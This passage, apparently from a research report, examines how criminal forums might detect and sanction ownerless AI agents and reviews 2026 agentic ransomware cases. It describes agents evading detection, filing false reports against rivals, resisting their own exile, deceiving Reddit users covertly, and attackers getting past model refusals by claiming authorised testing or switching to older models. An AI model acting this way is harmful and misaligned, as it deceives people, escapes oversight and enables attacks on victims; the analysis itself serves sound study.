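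Judges still could not reliably tell the AI from a person in longer conversations. In fifteen-minute conversations with 205 new participants, they picked GPT-5 in character as the human 59% of the time. A forum administrator may have months of messages to read, but nobody has tested whether that helps.

The students did slightly better than the people recruited online. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* suggests this may be because they could ask each other about campus life. Criminals who have worked in the same circles for years might have a similar advantage.

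Bergen concluded that the models could seem human but often needed a person to tell them how. An agent with no owner would lack that help, but a newer study suggests that models now need it less. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), Segersven and Henttonen gave ChatGPT 5.2 the same description of the game that the human players received and had it write its own instructions. They added only a rule that its answers should be about as long as the human's. They expected the model to fail because the test was in Finnish, which is scarce in training data and has everyday speech that differs markedly from the formal language. In 36 games, the judges' final answers were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times.

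There were so few games that judges who were normally right 65% of the time could have scored this badly by chance. The reasons the judges gave help explain their mistakes. When they relied on language, and especially on slang, wrong answers outnumbered right ones by 35 percentage points. They did somewhat better when they looked for personal memories and tastes, or for known weaknesses of language models.

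This suggests that ransomware programs may not be able to rely on native Russian speakers to spot an AI outsider, since a model has far more Russian than Finnish text to learn from. Questions about experience may work better. Segersven and Henttonen cite an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model got the slang and facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear. A ransomware program could ask applicants what it was like to wait for a large ransom, although an honest human beginner would also have little to say.

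Judges in these tests also knew that one of their two partners was an AI. A forum member usually has only one conversation to judge and no warning that the other party might be an AI. An online game called *Human or Not?* came closer to those conditions, because each player chatted with just one partner for two minutes and then guessed whether it was a person or a bot. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 million people played, and that they were right 68% of the time overall but only 60% when the partner was a bot.

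Reading a whole discussion does not make AI much easier to spot. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people who compared a real online discussion with an AI-generated one picked the real one 61% of the time, and longer discussions were not significantly easier to judge.

Knowing someone personally may help more. In *Individual Turing Test* (2026), an AI imitated a particular person's replies. Five strangers often preferred the imitation to the real replies, while seven acquaintances chose the real ones most often. Both groups were tiny, but the result makes sense. Old partners might notice if an AI took over a member's account, but they would have no earlier messages to compare with a newcomer's.

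### Detection software

Administrators could also use software. Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Turing Bench*, took 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's tests and had programs pick the human in each pair. The original human judges had been right 55% of the time. GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for statistical patterns typical of language models, was right 89% of the time. Two general-purpose language models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, were right 78% and 76% of the time.

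These two models were right more than 90% of the time when the AI had no character to play, but less than 60% of the time when it did. GPTZero was about equally accurate in both cases.

Forum members, however, seldom know that exactly one of two accounts is an AI. GPTZero's accuracy fell to 77% when it classified one conversation at a time. The AIs in the test were also older models, so GPTZero's makers may have had examples of their writing to learn from. It did poorly on ELIZA, which does not write like a language model. Hager and colleagues concluded that GPTZero detects language models rather than AI in general, so it might also miss an agent built on an unfamiliar model.

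### Why complaints reveal only the clumsy ones

Members of criminal forums do notice some AI-written posts. Hughes and colleagues selected 97,895 discussion threads from November 2022 to December 2025 that mentioned AI or appeared in sections about it, and read about 3,200 of them closely. Members were annoyed by people who tried to build a reputation by using chatbots to write long, bullet-pointed explanations of basic security. One member mocked a poster whom everyone still recognised despite a new username, a new tone and chatbot-written posts. Others complained that they had come to the forum to talk to humans.

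Most of the examples seem to come from careless people using chatbots. This is only an impression, because Hughes and colleagues do not count how many of the accused accounts had a person behind them.

Members noticed these posts because they were bad. An agent that wrote well would attract no complaints, so the number of complaints doesn't show how many such agents there are. If members exposed 50 AI accounts in a year, the forum might have had 55 of them or 5,000. The researchers' choice of threads adds to the problem, because an agent that quietly bought network access would appear in their data only if somebody accused it or the conversation turned to AI.

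Some members also know how to disguise automation. In threads about running fake social media accounts, they advise each other to start slowly, add random delays and avoid repeating themselves.

### AI accounts on Reddit

An experiment on the discussion site Reddit shows how much AI activity can go unnoticed. From November 2024 to March 2025, University of Zurich researchers secretly used AI accounts to reply to posts in r/ChangeMyView, a section with almost 4 million users. People there post an opinion and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind.

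Their summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), explains the procedure:

1. A language model wrote 16 possible replies to a post. For some posts, it also received guesses about the poster's age, gender and politics, which another model had drawn from the poster's last 100 contributions.
2. A language model compared the replies in a knockout tournament.
3. A researcher checked that the winning reply was not harmful.
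4. The reply went online after a random delay of between 10 minutes and 3 hours.

The researchers' AI accounts posted 1,783 comments on Reddit, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that some accounts pretended to be a rape victim or a trauma counsellor. The researchers wrote that users never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments. The personalised replies earned a delta, which users award to comments that change their view, 18% of the time, compared with 3% for ordinary comments. The accounts also collected more than 10,000 points of reputation. A criminal forum that judged members by their reviews might well have promoted these accounts.

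Some users may have had suspicions they didn't share, and the researchers could have removed any reply that looked strange. Winning an argument on Reddit is also easier than dealing with criminal partners for months. Still, Reddit's chief legal officer said that neither the company nor the moderators had known about the experiment beforehand, according to 404 Media. Nobody had recognised the accounts as AI, but Reddit easily banned them all once it learned of them.

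### When people posed as agents

The administrators of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents only that opened in January 2026, had the opposite task of recognising people and keeping them out, and they failed. Agents had to solve a puzzle before posting, but *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) notes that a person could also solve it, by hand or with a language model, and then post through an agent's account. Fortune (2026) reported that a researcher at the security company Wiz wrote on the company's blog that Moltbook could not tell an AI from a human using a script.

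Moltbook advertised 1.5 million agents. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, using a database the site had left open, found 17,000 people behind them, or about 88 agents per person.

In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to separate agents that acted by themselves from those that people were prompting. Many agents on Moltbook woke up on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, and decided whether to post. A person who tells an agent to post breaks this rhythm. Li therefore divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by their average length. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give a ratio of about 0.2, while gaps of 1, 1, 2 and 20 hours give a ratio well above 1.

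Li treated a ratio below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and a ratio above 1 as a sign of human prompting. Among 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15% were below 0.5, 55% were above 1, and the remaining 30% were unclear.

The method is ingenious but hard to check. Signs of human involvement in the posts' wording, such as advertising, did not match the timing, so Li relied instead on a 44-hour outage, after which every agent had to log in again. But the paper says in one place that accounts with irregular timing returned first, and in another that the regular ones did.

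Timing did help link accounts on Moltbook. Four accounts wrote about a third of all comments there, and when several of the four commented on the same post, their comments typically appeared 12 seconds apart. Li concluded that one person controlled them. Li would not have been able to link them by their writing, which was more varied than that of ordinary accounts. Forum administrators could use timing the same way to find accounts run by one agent, unless the agent tries to spread out its activity.

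But even a perfect version of Li's method would show only whether somebody was prompting an agent, not whether it had an owner. An agent can post on schedule for months while its owner pays the bills and collects the profits. According to 10a Labs, people write the files that set each Moltbook agent's personality and posting rules. If the person who wrote such a file abandoned the agent and it could pay for itself, its posts might not change.

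### Timing, hidden instructions and phone calls

An account that answers within seconds at any hour might be an AI or several people sharing a login. An agent can also delay its replies, as the accounts on Reddit did, so speed is most useful for catching agents that nobody has told to slow down. On Moltbook, 10a Labs saw a burst of about 5,000 posts in one minute, too many for a person to type, though a person could have written a script to post them.

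Administrators could also hide an instruction in a message. A human reader would ignore it, but a language model might follow it. A reply that followed the instruction would be good evidence that a model had processed the message, but not that an agent ran the account, because a person might have pasted the message into a chatbot for translation and sent back its output. A normal reply would be only weak evidence that no model was involved, since developers try to train models to ignore such instructions.

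Live calls looked like a more promising way to detect AI agents in early 2026. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested systems that hold spoken conversations, and none of them passed as human. But listeners judged real human speech to be human only 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese, so a forum that relied on such judgments might turn away many genuine members. Better voice systems may also have appeared since.

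Careful members might also refuse to speak on calls, because a recording of their voice could help the police. An agent could hire someone to take the call. One fraudster in the threads that Hughes and colleagues read claimed to use live voice cloning and fake video calls, although other members doubted how well voice cloning works.

### Who might be behind the account

None of these tests measured whether people can tell if anyone is running an AI. Researchers, companies or users ran every AI tested, so none of the tests included an ownerless agent. Even the record of JadePuffer's commands revealed little about the person behind it.

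Administrators would have to look beyond the chat, for example at who pays for the servers and who spends the ransoms. But a human controller who left the profits untouched for a year could produce the same financial trail as the agent in the hypothetical case.

An undercover police officer could also use an AI persona to join a forum, make friends and ask questions without spending any criminal income. Criminals already worry about infiltrators, and administrators would find it hard to tell a police persona from an ownerless agent until it did something police are unlikely to do, such as attack a hospital.

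This suspicion might lead them to exclude the agent for the wrong reason, which would still protect them, or to go after the wrong people. LockBitSupp's search for infiltrators, for example, would have missed the agent in the invented case, because the agent had brought in ransoms.

### Why a good test can still mostly flag people

Ownerless agents would probably be rare at first, which would make them hard to find even with an accurate test. Suppose 20 of a forum's 10,000 accounts belong to ownerless agents and the rest to people. A test that catches 90% of the agents and wrongly flags 5% of the people would flag 18 agents and 499 people, so only about one in 29 flagged accounts would be an agent.

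The table shows how this changes under other assumptions:

| Situation | Agents flagged | People flagged | Agents as a share of flagged accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test as described | 18 | 499 | 3.5% |
| 2,000 of the people write with chatbots, and the test flags half of them | 18 | 1,399 | 1.3% |
| The test is right 77% of the time about agents and people alike | 15 | 2,295 | 0.7% |
| Flagged accounts take a second test, equally accurate and independent of the first | 16 | 25 | 39% |

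The 77% is GPTZero's accuracy on single conversations, though its errors may not be evenly divided between people and AIs.

Human members' use of AI makes it harder to tell an agent from a person, because a detector that recognises a chatbot's style will flag anyone who writes with one. A Russian-speaking criminal, for example, may need a chatbot's help to negotiate with an American company. A forum that banned everyone who wrote with AI would lose many useful members.

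Some accounts may also belong to AI agents with human controllers. If the forum had 500 of these, a test that caught 90% of all AIs would flag 450 of them, or 25 for every ownerless agent it caught. Administrators would then have to find out which of the flagged agents were ownerless, which they cannot do with any test of writing or speech.

A second test would help a great deal if it made different mistakes from the first, but the mistakes may overlap. A person who runs every message through a chatbot could fail a test of writing style, then fail a second test because the chatbot obeys a hidden instruction. A live call would be less likely to repeat the first test's mistakes, but calling all 517 flagged members for half an hour each would take about 260 hours.

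Detection would be easier in a small ransomware program. LockBit's leaked panel listed 73 affiliates. If one of them were an ownerless agent, the original test would probably catch it and wrongly flag about four people. The operator could investigate all five accounts closely, though some might belong to the program's best earners.

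## What can be done to an agent with no owner

If the operator correctly concludes that an ownerless agent runs one of those five accounts, banning the account takes a few seconds. But criminals usually also want a penalty to leave the offender afraid or unable to try again. Their harshest penalties involve hurting a person, so they can't be used on an agent with no owner.

### Which penalties still work

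| Penalty | How it works on a person | What it does to an ownerless agent |
|---|---|---|
| Informing the police | Prison, or the fear of it | Police have nobody to arrest, but can seize servers and money |
| Exposure | Police, rivals and blackmailers learn a real name | Nothing, since it has no real name |
| Violence | Injury and fear | Nothing, except through people who help it |
| Loss of reputation | Partners refuse to deal | The same, until it returns under another name |
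| Loss of deposit | Costs money | The same, and it has less to spend on servers |
| Loss of access | Costs income and tools | The same, until it gets back in or finds a substitute |

Administrators could expose the agent by publishing its payment addresses, servers and patterns of activity instead of a name. Partners could then refuse its coins and perhaps recognise its new accounts, until it changed these identifying details too.

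A penalty can change an agent's behaviour or disable it. Losing a $5,000 deposit may lead an agent to obey the rules next time, if it keeps a record of the loss and takes it into account. The loss also leaves the agent $5,000 less to spend on servers. The earlier deterrence calculation covered only the first effect. The second is often weaker but more reliable, because it doesn't depend on how the agent makes decisions.

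*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) discusses penalties for AI agents that secretly cooperate, for example to fix prices. It cites a simulation in which pricing programs learned by trial and error to keep prices high together. Collusion fell almost to zero as the penalty for it grew. Each penalty changed those programs because it was part of the formula they learned from. A language model usually doesn't change while people use it, so an agent built on one learns from a ban only if it writes the ban down and reads the note later.

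Idowu and colleagues also propose three degrees of exclusion: restricting an agent to low-value partners under closer scrutiny, removing it temporarily, and banning it permanently. Restriction may have an advantage for a ransomware program, because the agent still has an account worth keeping and administrators can watch it. A banned agent may return under a name they don't know.

### Experiments with penalties

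In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven language-model agents play 15 rounds of a public-goods game, in which players can contribute to a common pot or free-ride on the others. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens, joined one of two groups and decided how much to put in that group's pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and split it equally among the group's members. In one group, members could also spend a token to deduct three from another member or to give another member one.

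| Players | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose the group with penalties | Gave 5 tokens or fewer | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, in an earlier study | 18.3 | 93% by the end | Almost none by the end | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 0.60 |

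The last two are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues concluded that such models often fail to cooperate, but o3-mini at medium effort never gave so little. They ran two of their five reasoning setups only once, and all the models date from before spring 2025.

o1-mini usually joined the group without penalties, and in one explanation it wrote that giving nothing there would maximise its own payoff. An agent that reasoned this way would presumably choose the most permissive forum it could find. But because the players chose their own group, the experiment can't show how penalties affected their behaviour.

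Two studies compared how much language models contributed in games with and without punishment. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5 in groups of four. The option to punish lowered last-round contributions at every size, by between 0.25 and 2.3 tokens, whereas among people it raises them from about 3 tokens to 15. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) used a similar game with small open models. Final contributions were lower with punishment in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, in one case by about half of the amount each player had available.

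These results partly reflect the models' poor choice of whom to punish. At three of Teo's six sizes, they punished generous players more than selfish ones. Human administrators who punished the right accounts might get a better response.

Some models respond awkwardly to threats. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant. A regulation required certified suppliers for large purchases. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800. When the prompt stated the requirement without mentioning a penalty, ten of the twelve models obeyed every time.

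The researchers then added that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400. Gemini 3 Flash obeyed only 34% of the time and Gemma 4 only 48%, while five models still obeyed every time. When the audit was likely and the fine was $7,200, Gemini obeyed every time again. The researchers compare this to a study of daycare centres, where parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they treated it as a price.

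For some agents, then, a rule against attacking hospitals might work better with no stated penalty than with the threat of losing a $500 deposit. Publicising punishments might also help. When the fine was small and the regulation was stated more vaguely, Grok 4.1 Fast obeyed 8% of the time, but 92% of the time after learning that another company had paid a fine. Under the same conditions, however, an urgent deadline reduced every model's compliance to 9% or less. Ransomware programs that remove affiliates after ten idle days also impose a deadline.

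Okamoto and colleagues never imposed a fine, so their experiment shows how models react to a threat, not what they learn from a penalty.

### When agents can expel each other

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested removing agents from three simulations: a social network, a competition between chatbots and a shared fishery. In each, half the agents ran on a model that the researchers had trained on bad advice and insecure code, which made it more likely to break rules in general. Any agent could report another, and at first a single report permanently removed the accused.

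In the social network and the chatbot competition, the badly trained agents filed many false reports against their competitors, although nobody had taught them to. The simulation removed well-behaved agents almost as fast as the others. An agent on a criminal forum could similarly bring false complaints against human rivals in arbitration. Forums often decide such cases on chat logs, which a language model can easily invent.

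Ye and Steinhardt's most reliable remedy gives every agent a reliability score. With v confirmed reports and f false ones, the score is

(2 + v) / (3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f)),

where k sets how harshly false reports count. A newcomer starts at 0.67. If k is 3, one false report cuts the score to 0.33 and a second to 0.17. Reports from agents with low scores count for less, and a checker examines an accused agent only when the reports against it add up to at least 0.67. This system came first or second among five designs in 11 of 12 tests. It would fail on a forum that let agents replace a ruined score with a new account, which the simulation did not allow.

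A threat of exclusion can deter an agent only if the agent prefers not to be excluded. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, had five agents share a fishery and vote on laws they wrote, including laws to exile members. One Qwen model seemed to have this preference. It voted for exile laws it had written 85% of the time when they would remove another agent, but only 3% of the time when they would remove the model itself. But in a separate test, where models voted on a law that would remove them, adding one sentence could move approval from 2.5% to 91%. An ownerless agent's response to a ban might therefore depend heavily on instructions that somebody wrote long ago.

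The agents were also reluctant to exile each other. Laws that named a member for exile passed only 1.6% of the time across the standard games, some with plenty of fish and some without. In games where the fishery could not feed everyone, including versions that gave the agents extra reasoning or a reserve of money, they still passed only 6.2% of the time. In a controlled repeat, the same law passed 8% of the time if it named the victim at once and 55% if the removal would happen later. If AI agents ever made up much of a forum's membership, the result of a vote like the one XSS held on LockBitSupp's return could depend on how the administrators presented it.

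### Why an agent on a real forum may differ

Small changes in presentation can outweigh the effect of a penalty. Bin Tareaf found that reversing the order of two possible actions reduced one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points, with every payoff unchanged. Models may also act out a familiar story. In one game, no agent's choices could affect another agent, but the description given to the players made it sound as if they shared a threatened resource. Claude took as little as possible to protect the group, and went bankrupt. *Same Method, Different Task*, the November 2026 paper that reports this result, calls it suggestive because the game was not a proper test of cooperation.

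The stakes also differ, because tokens in these games do not pay for the players' servers, and a player that loses them keeps running. An agent that has supported itself through crime for months is unusual, because agents that handled penalties badly would have tended to run out of money first. The average behaviour of models in a laboratory is therefore a poor guide to how it would behave. Still, the experiments show that nobody should assume an agent will respond to penalties as a person would, which is a reason to prefer measures that disable it.

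### The same gap in the law

Legal scholars have the same problem of finding someone to punish. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) imagines AI agents that plan crimes and hire people for parts of the work through job sites such as Fiverr and Upwork. For each of five scenarios, Krook asks whether the user, the agent, its developer or the hired people would be criminally liable. Only one of the 20 answers is a clear yes, for a user who deliberately ordered the crime.

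If the agent turned to crime by itself, the user did not intend it and the developer did not foresee it. The people it hired may not have known what they were part of, and the agent is not a legal person. Lawyers call this a responsibility gap.

Krook rejects punishing the agent itself. If a court punished one running copy, the user could start another. If it punished the whole model, it would also penalise copies that had done nothing wrong. Forums face almost the same dilemma. If administrators ban an account, the agent can open a new one, but banning everyone who uses the same model would exclude many human members.

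Krook would instead extend people's liability. One suggestion is modelled on a British law on dangerous animals, under which a keeper can be liable for harm an escaped animal causes, even if the keeper didn't intend it. Criminals could adopt such a rule more easily than a parliament could, because they don't have to prove intent or respect anyone's rights. They could hold whoever introduced the agent liable, much as they would under a sponsorship system. But the rule only works if there is a keeper to hold liable, so it suits an agent that has escaped from a living controller and is useless if the controller has died or can't be found.

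Fagan, who studied how AI agents come to have no owner, proposes assigning them new ones. If an untraceable agent runs on a server that only one person or company uses, it should belong to that person or company. If it runs in a large company's cloud, it should belong to the first person who gains decrypted access and takes control of it. Where capturing an agent costs more than it is worth, governments or charities could pay a bounty.

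This proposal suits a community without law surprisingly well, since many of its members already make their money by taking control of other people's computers. A forum could pay the bounty out of its fees. But Fagan relies on courts to recognise the new owner and on tax authorities to collect from them. A criminal who captured the agent could keep the capture secret and use the agent to continue attacking hospitals. The community would at least have a person to punish again, if it could identify them.

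*A Criminology of Machines* (Campedelli, 2025) argues that criminologists should stop treating AI only as a tool and study agents as participants in society. Campedelli asks whether theories of crime developed for humans will be enough to explain what agents do to each other. The experiments suggest that theories of deterrence, at least, will need to change.

Campedelli also separates deviant behaviour, which breaks a group's expectations, from unlawful and criminal behaviour. Nearly everything a ransomware affiliate does is criminal, but other criminals would consider only some of it deviant. A forum that wanted to hold agents to its red lines would have to state them precisely, because an agent could not infer them from the law.

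### Pressing the people around it

An ownerless agent may still need people, for example to turn cryptocurrency into cash, open an account that requires identity documents or take a live call. Krook points out that when nobody can identify an agent's user, its hired helpers may be the only people the police can find, which gives the police a strong incentive to hold them responsible. Criminals would have the same incentive to hold the helpers responsible, and fewer scruples about doing so.

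Fear would probably not cut off the supply of helpers. Suppose a helper faces a 5% chance of a beating that they would pay $200,000 to avoid. They would want an extra $10,000 for the job, which is only 2% of the $500,000 ransom in the earlier example. The agent could also divide the work into errands that each look innocent. Helpers who don't know they are working for a criminal would have no reason to ask for extra pay, and threats against criminals' helpers would not deter them. Hurting them afterwards would punish people who had done nothing wrong and might bring in the police.

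Helpers are more useful for what they know or control. A helper may know which wallet paid them or which hosting account they opened for the agent. Krook notes that an agent might tell a helper what its human instructed it to do, which could reveal whether it has a controller. A money launderer holding the agent's funds can keep them.

Access brokers are easier to pressure because they have reputations and deposits of their own. A forum could fine any broker who sold to a banned agent, even if the broker had not recognised it. Brokers would then have a reason to check their buyers or insist on a human guarantor. But they would also lose business from honest newcomers, and might move to a forum without the rule.

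The agent's hosting company can shut down the servers it runs on. Some hosts cater to criminals and ignore police complaints, but they find many of their customers on forums, so a forum's administrators may have more influence over them than the police do. An ordinary cloud company has no such reason to listen to criminals, although it might act on an anonymous complaint with good evidence.

### Reporting the agent

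Administrators could also report the agent to the company that developed its model. They would probably not know which customer account it used, but they would have the exact wording and times of its messages. If the developer kept records, it could search them for the same text and close the account. Developers look for such misuse. Krook cites Anthropic's discovery in 2025 that hackers were using its Claude model to attack about thirty organisations.

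The agent could respond by opening another account or switching to another company. It could also run an openly available model on rented servers, which, as Krook observes, requires no account with the developer, so the developer would have none to close. A report would therefore do the most damage to an agent that worked much less well without one particular company's model.

Reporting the agent to the police is riskier. Police could seize its servers and money, but they would also learn about the forum and might keep the agent running to collect evidence against everyone else. An administrator who sent only a server address and a payment address would reveal less.

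The agent could also inform on the administrators. After months in a ransomware program, it might hold chat logs, payment addresses and details of other members' attacks. It could send all of these to the police without risking arrest, whereas a human informer usually has their own crimes to hide. Expelling an ownerless agent would give it a reason to inform, and the administrators' threat to report it in return would be less effective. Whether it informed would depend on its goals, but administrators might reasonably hesitate to expel it.

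### Attacking it

Criminals have a long record of removing each other's software. In 2004 the Netsky worm deleted two rivals, MyDoom and Bagle, from computers it infected. In 2010 the sellers of SpyEye, a program for stealing banking details, offered a feature called "Kill Zeus" that removed Zeus, the market leader. Mirai, which took over internet-connected cameras and routers in 2016, shut down competing malware and closed the ports other attackers could use to get in.

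These attackers were competing for machines rather than enforcing rules. That is encouraging in one respect, because a criminal who drives the agent out of a company's network can keep the victim, whereas a program that excludes an agent loses income. But the company is no better off, and an attacker who fights over a hospital may do as much harm as the agent.

Stealing the agent's money would pay even better. An attacker might break into its server and copy its wallet keys, or send it a message with instructions to make a payment, hoping it would comply. If either method worked, the thief would keep the money, and other members would benefit without having to organise or pay for anything. An agent known to have no owner might attract many thieves, because no human partner would come after them. But the agent might defend itself well, since it breaks into networks itself.

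The obvious objection to all this is that copies of the agent survive. Unlike a person who escapes arrest, a program can be in many places at once, and destroying nine copies out of ten achieves little if the tenth can rent nine new servers the same afternoon. Idowu and colleagues add that someone can alter an agent slightly and present it as a new one with no record.

But every copy needs somewhere to run, a model to run on and money to pay for both. Copying an agent reproduces its skills and notes, but not its money. To join a program under ten names, ten copies need ten accounts, ten deposits and ten histories of successful deals. If the copies share a wallet, they can all lose their income to one theft. Separate wallets are safer, but the agent has to fund each one and keep the payments from revealing that the wallets are connected.

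The strength of this reply depends on how much the agent has already earned. At about a dollar an hour, the running cost mentioned earlier, ten copies cost $7,200 a month. An agent with $5,000 would have to shut some of them down within weeks of losing its access to ransomware programs. An affiliate's 80% share of a single $100,000 ransom would keep all ten running for 11 months, long enough to try many other forums. The agent in the invented case had collected from four victims before it attacked the hospital. To stop it, somebody would have to cut off its money as well as its accounts before the surviving copies could move the remaining funds.

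## Attacks by autonomous agents and what they needed from other criminals

Cutting off an agent's accounts and money stops it only if it can't replace them elsewhere. Several attacks in 2026 give some idea of what AI agents still need from other criminals. Investigators found signs of a person behind each attack, so none is a case of an ownerless agent. But the agents had already managed without some of the services that criminals usually buy from each other.

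### JadePuffer's missing key

The agent in the JadePuffer attack of late June 2026 came closest to working alone. It entered a company's server through a flaw that the software's developer had fixed 14 months earlier, then moved to a second server that held the company's databases. There it encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and left a ransom note.

Clark inferred from the commands that a language model was choosing them. Many of the commands contained comments explaining why a step was worthwhile, which people rarely write in commands they will use once. After one failed login, the agent worked out the cause and sent a corrected 15-line script within 31 seconds. It also responded to text planted on the target in a way that made sense only if it had understood the text. This suggests that forum administrators may be able to catch agents with hidden instructions.

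Sysdig called the attack the first that a model had run end to end, although a person set it up and chose the victim. Sysdig does not know who that person was and found no link to any established ransomware group, according to CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*.

The agent also used an administrator's password that Clark never saw it steal. CyberScoop takes this as a sign that a person had obtained the password in an earlier break-in. That person could have bought it from an access broker, but there is no evidence of a sale.

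The agent broke in but botched the extortion. It displayed the encryption key once without saving it, so the victim could not have recovered the records by paying. The bitcoin address in the note appears as an example in bitcoin's documentation. It is also a real wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin over the years and may belong to a stranger who collects whatever people send there by mistake. A ransomware program would have kept the keys and supplied a working decryptor.

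JadePuffer returned to the same server in July with new ransomware, which Clark (2026) calls ENCFORGE in *JADEPUFFER evolves*. The software targets about 180 types of file, including trained AI models, and fixes the earlier problem with the key by letting the attacker keep one that can unlock the files. When the ransomware failed to download normally, the agent worked through six scripts in under five and a half minutes until it found another way to install it. Clark connected the two attacks through the email address in their ransom notes.

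It is unclear who wrote ENCFORGE. ZeroFox's *JADEPUFFER and the Arrival of Agentic Ransomware Threats* suggests the attackers either had it before the first attack or built it quickly with the same AI tools. Antivirus products did not recognise it. ENCFORGE can't steal data, and Clark saw no leak site or payment portal. Mascellino's *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* (2026) contrasts this with most ransomware, whose operators also threaten to publish stolen files. JadePuffer relied on an email address and the victim's need for its files.

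### People and agents sharing the work

Investigators know much more about the Aur0ra attacks because an affiliate left a directory of working files open to the internet. It contained the affiliate's commands and conversations with Cursor, an AI coding assistant, so investigators could read what a person had asked the agent to do. Markovic quotes one instruction in which a person told the agent to stop guessing administrators' passwords and find quieter methods. The attackers also told the models that the work was authorised security testing.

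The Hacker News' *Aurora Ransomware Operators Use Cursor AI in Attacks Against 10 Targets* (2026) reports that the Cursor agent worked on 10 targets, but only after a person had given it login details or an existing way in. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations* reports that the agent did not always achieve its objectives. According to OODA Loop, Reuters counted at least seven companies with confirmed breaches. People made the initial break-ins and deployed the ransomware.

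CloudSEK (2026), a security company that studied the same affiliate, found that more than twenty organisations had been compromised between April and July. The affiliate depended on the Aur0ra program for several things:

- ransomware for Windows and Linux
- a site for negotiating with victims
- a leak site, which later listed four of the victims
- a laundering network that also handled other victims' payments.

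The affiliate got much of the rest elsewhere, including rented servers and publicly available attack tools. The ransomware was in storage rented from Cloudflare, an ordinary internet company.

The affiliate also respected at least one red line. Three months of target lists and scans contained no addresses from the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics that includes Russia. This is weak evidence of whether an AI agent would respect such a limit by itself, because a person chose the targets.

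There is less evidence about the AI's role in an attack on a British school in September 2026. In *3AM Hits European Schools*, Baciu attributes the attack to an affiliate of the 3AM ransomware program and thinks a person and a model shared the work. When a command failed, the attacker tried again after 40 to 101 seconds, and a complete rewrite of the command took no longer than a small correction. New tasks began only after a gap of several minutes. This pattern would make sense if a person chose each task and a model handled the retries.

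Baciu had no access to the attacker's computer and could not tell whether an agent was sending the commands or a person was copying them from a chatbot. Apart from the ransomware, the attacker mostly used tools that come with Windows and a few public ones. The ransomware was therefore the only known contribution from other criminals.

### Hundreds of retailers at $25 each

An unknown attacker went further in a campaign against online shops that began in July 2026. *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* (Sela, 2026) reconstructs the campaign from a server that held the attacker's logs and stolen data. Three open-source AI tools did nearly all the work. One looked for weaknesses, another broke in, and the third coordinated the campaign. The tools stole details of at least 600,000 unexpired credit cards from two companies and infected the websites of five with software that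 copies customers' card details.

The logs included 1,951 prompts that a person had typed in Chinese, only a few for each target. Many were as short as "dig deeper into the API". The person played a small part in the attacks, and investigators who saw only the victims' side might have missed it.

The stolen data and altered websites confirmed a substantial part of what the agents had written about their own success. For some of the other cases, Sela relied on the agents' reports together with logs of the attacks, so the count may contain a few errors.

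The agents did not need a criminal supplier for their software or for access to language models. The attacker paid for models through OpenRouter, a legitimate service that offers many companies' models, and probably spent $12,000 to $18,000 in total. Newer Anthropic models refused the coordinating tool's requests, without Anthropic having to identify anyone, so the tool used an older one.

The campaign also shows how an agent might cross a red line by accident. The agents' attempts to remove traces of a break-in sometimes disrupted the victim, and in one case destroyed its data. Similar damage at a hospital could cause a crackdown even if nobody had ordered an attack on patients.

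### What a lasting agent would have to get

An agent can carry out one attack with a single stolen password and a server that someone else paid for. To keep operating, it would also need a steady supply of victims, money and computers, and would have to replace any that others took away.

| Need | Usual criminal supplier | Possible substitute | Has the substitute worked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to networks | Access brokers | Break in itself | Yes, at retailers |
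| Malware | Ransomware programs and crypter sellers | Leaked code or its own tools | Yes, though JadePuffer's first attempt lost the key |
| Servers | Hosts that ignore complaints | Ordinary cloud companies | Yes |
| A language model | Sellers of stolen account keys | A paid account or an openly available model | Yes |
| Payment from victims | A program's brand, negotiation site and leak site | Email and its own wallet | No payment to JadePuffer is known |
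| Laundering | Shared laundering networks | Spend cryptocurrency directly | Not in these cases |

Access to company networks may be getting cheap. Between 10 and 15 September, the retail campaign's agents started 105 attack projects and compromised at least 27 companies. If each attempt cost about $25, each successful break-in cost roughly $100, whereas access brokers resell promising access for thousands. The comparison is inexact because some of the retail break-ins gave only limited access, while a broker may sell control of a company's whole network. But an agent that could reliably break in at that cost would lose little if brokers refused to sell to it.

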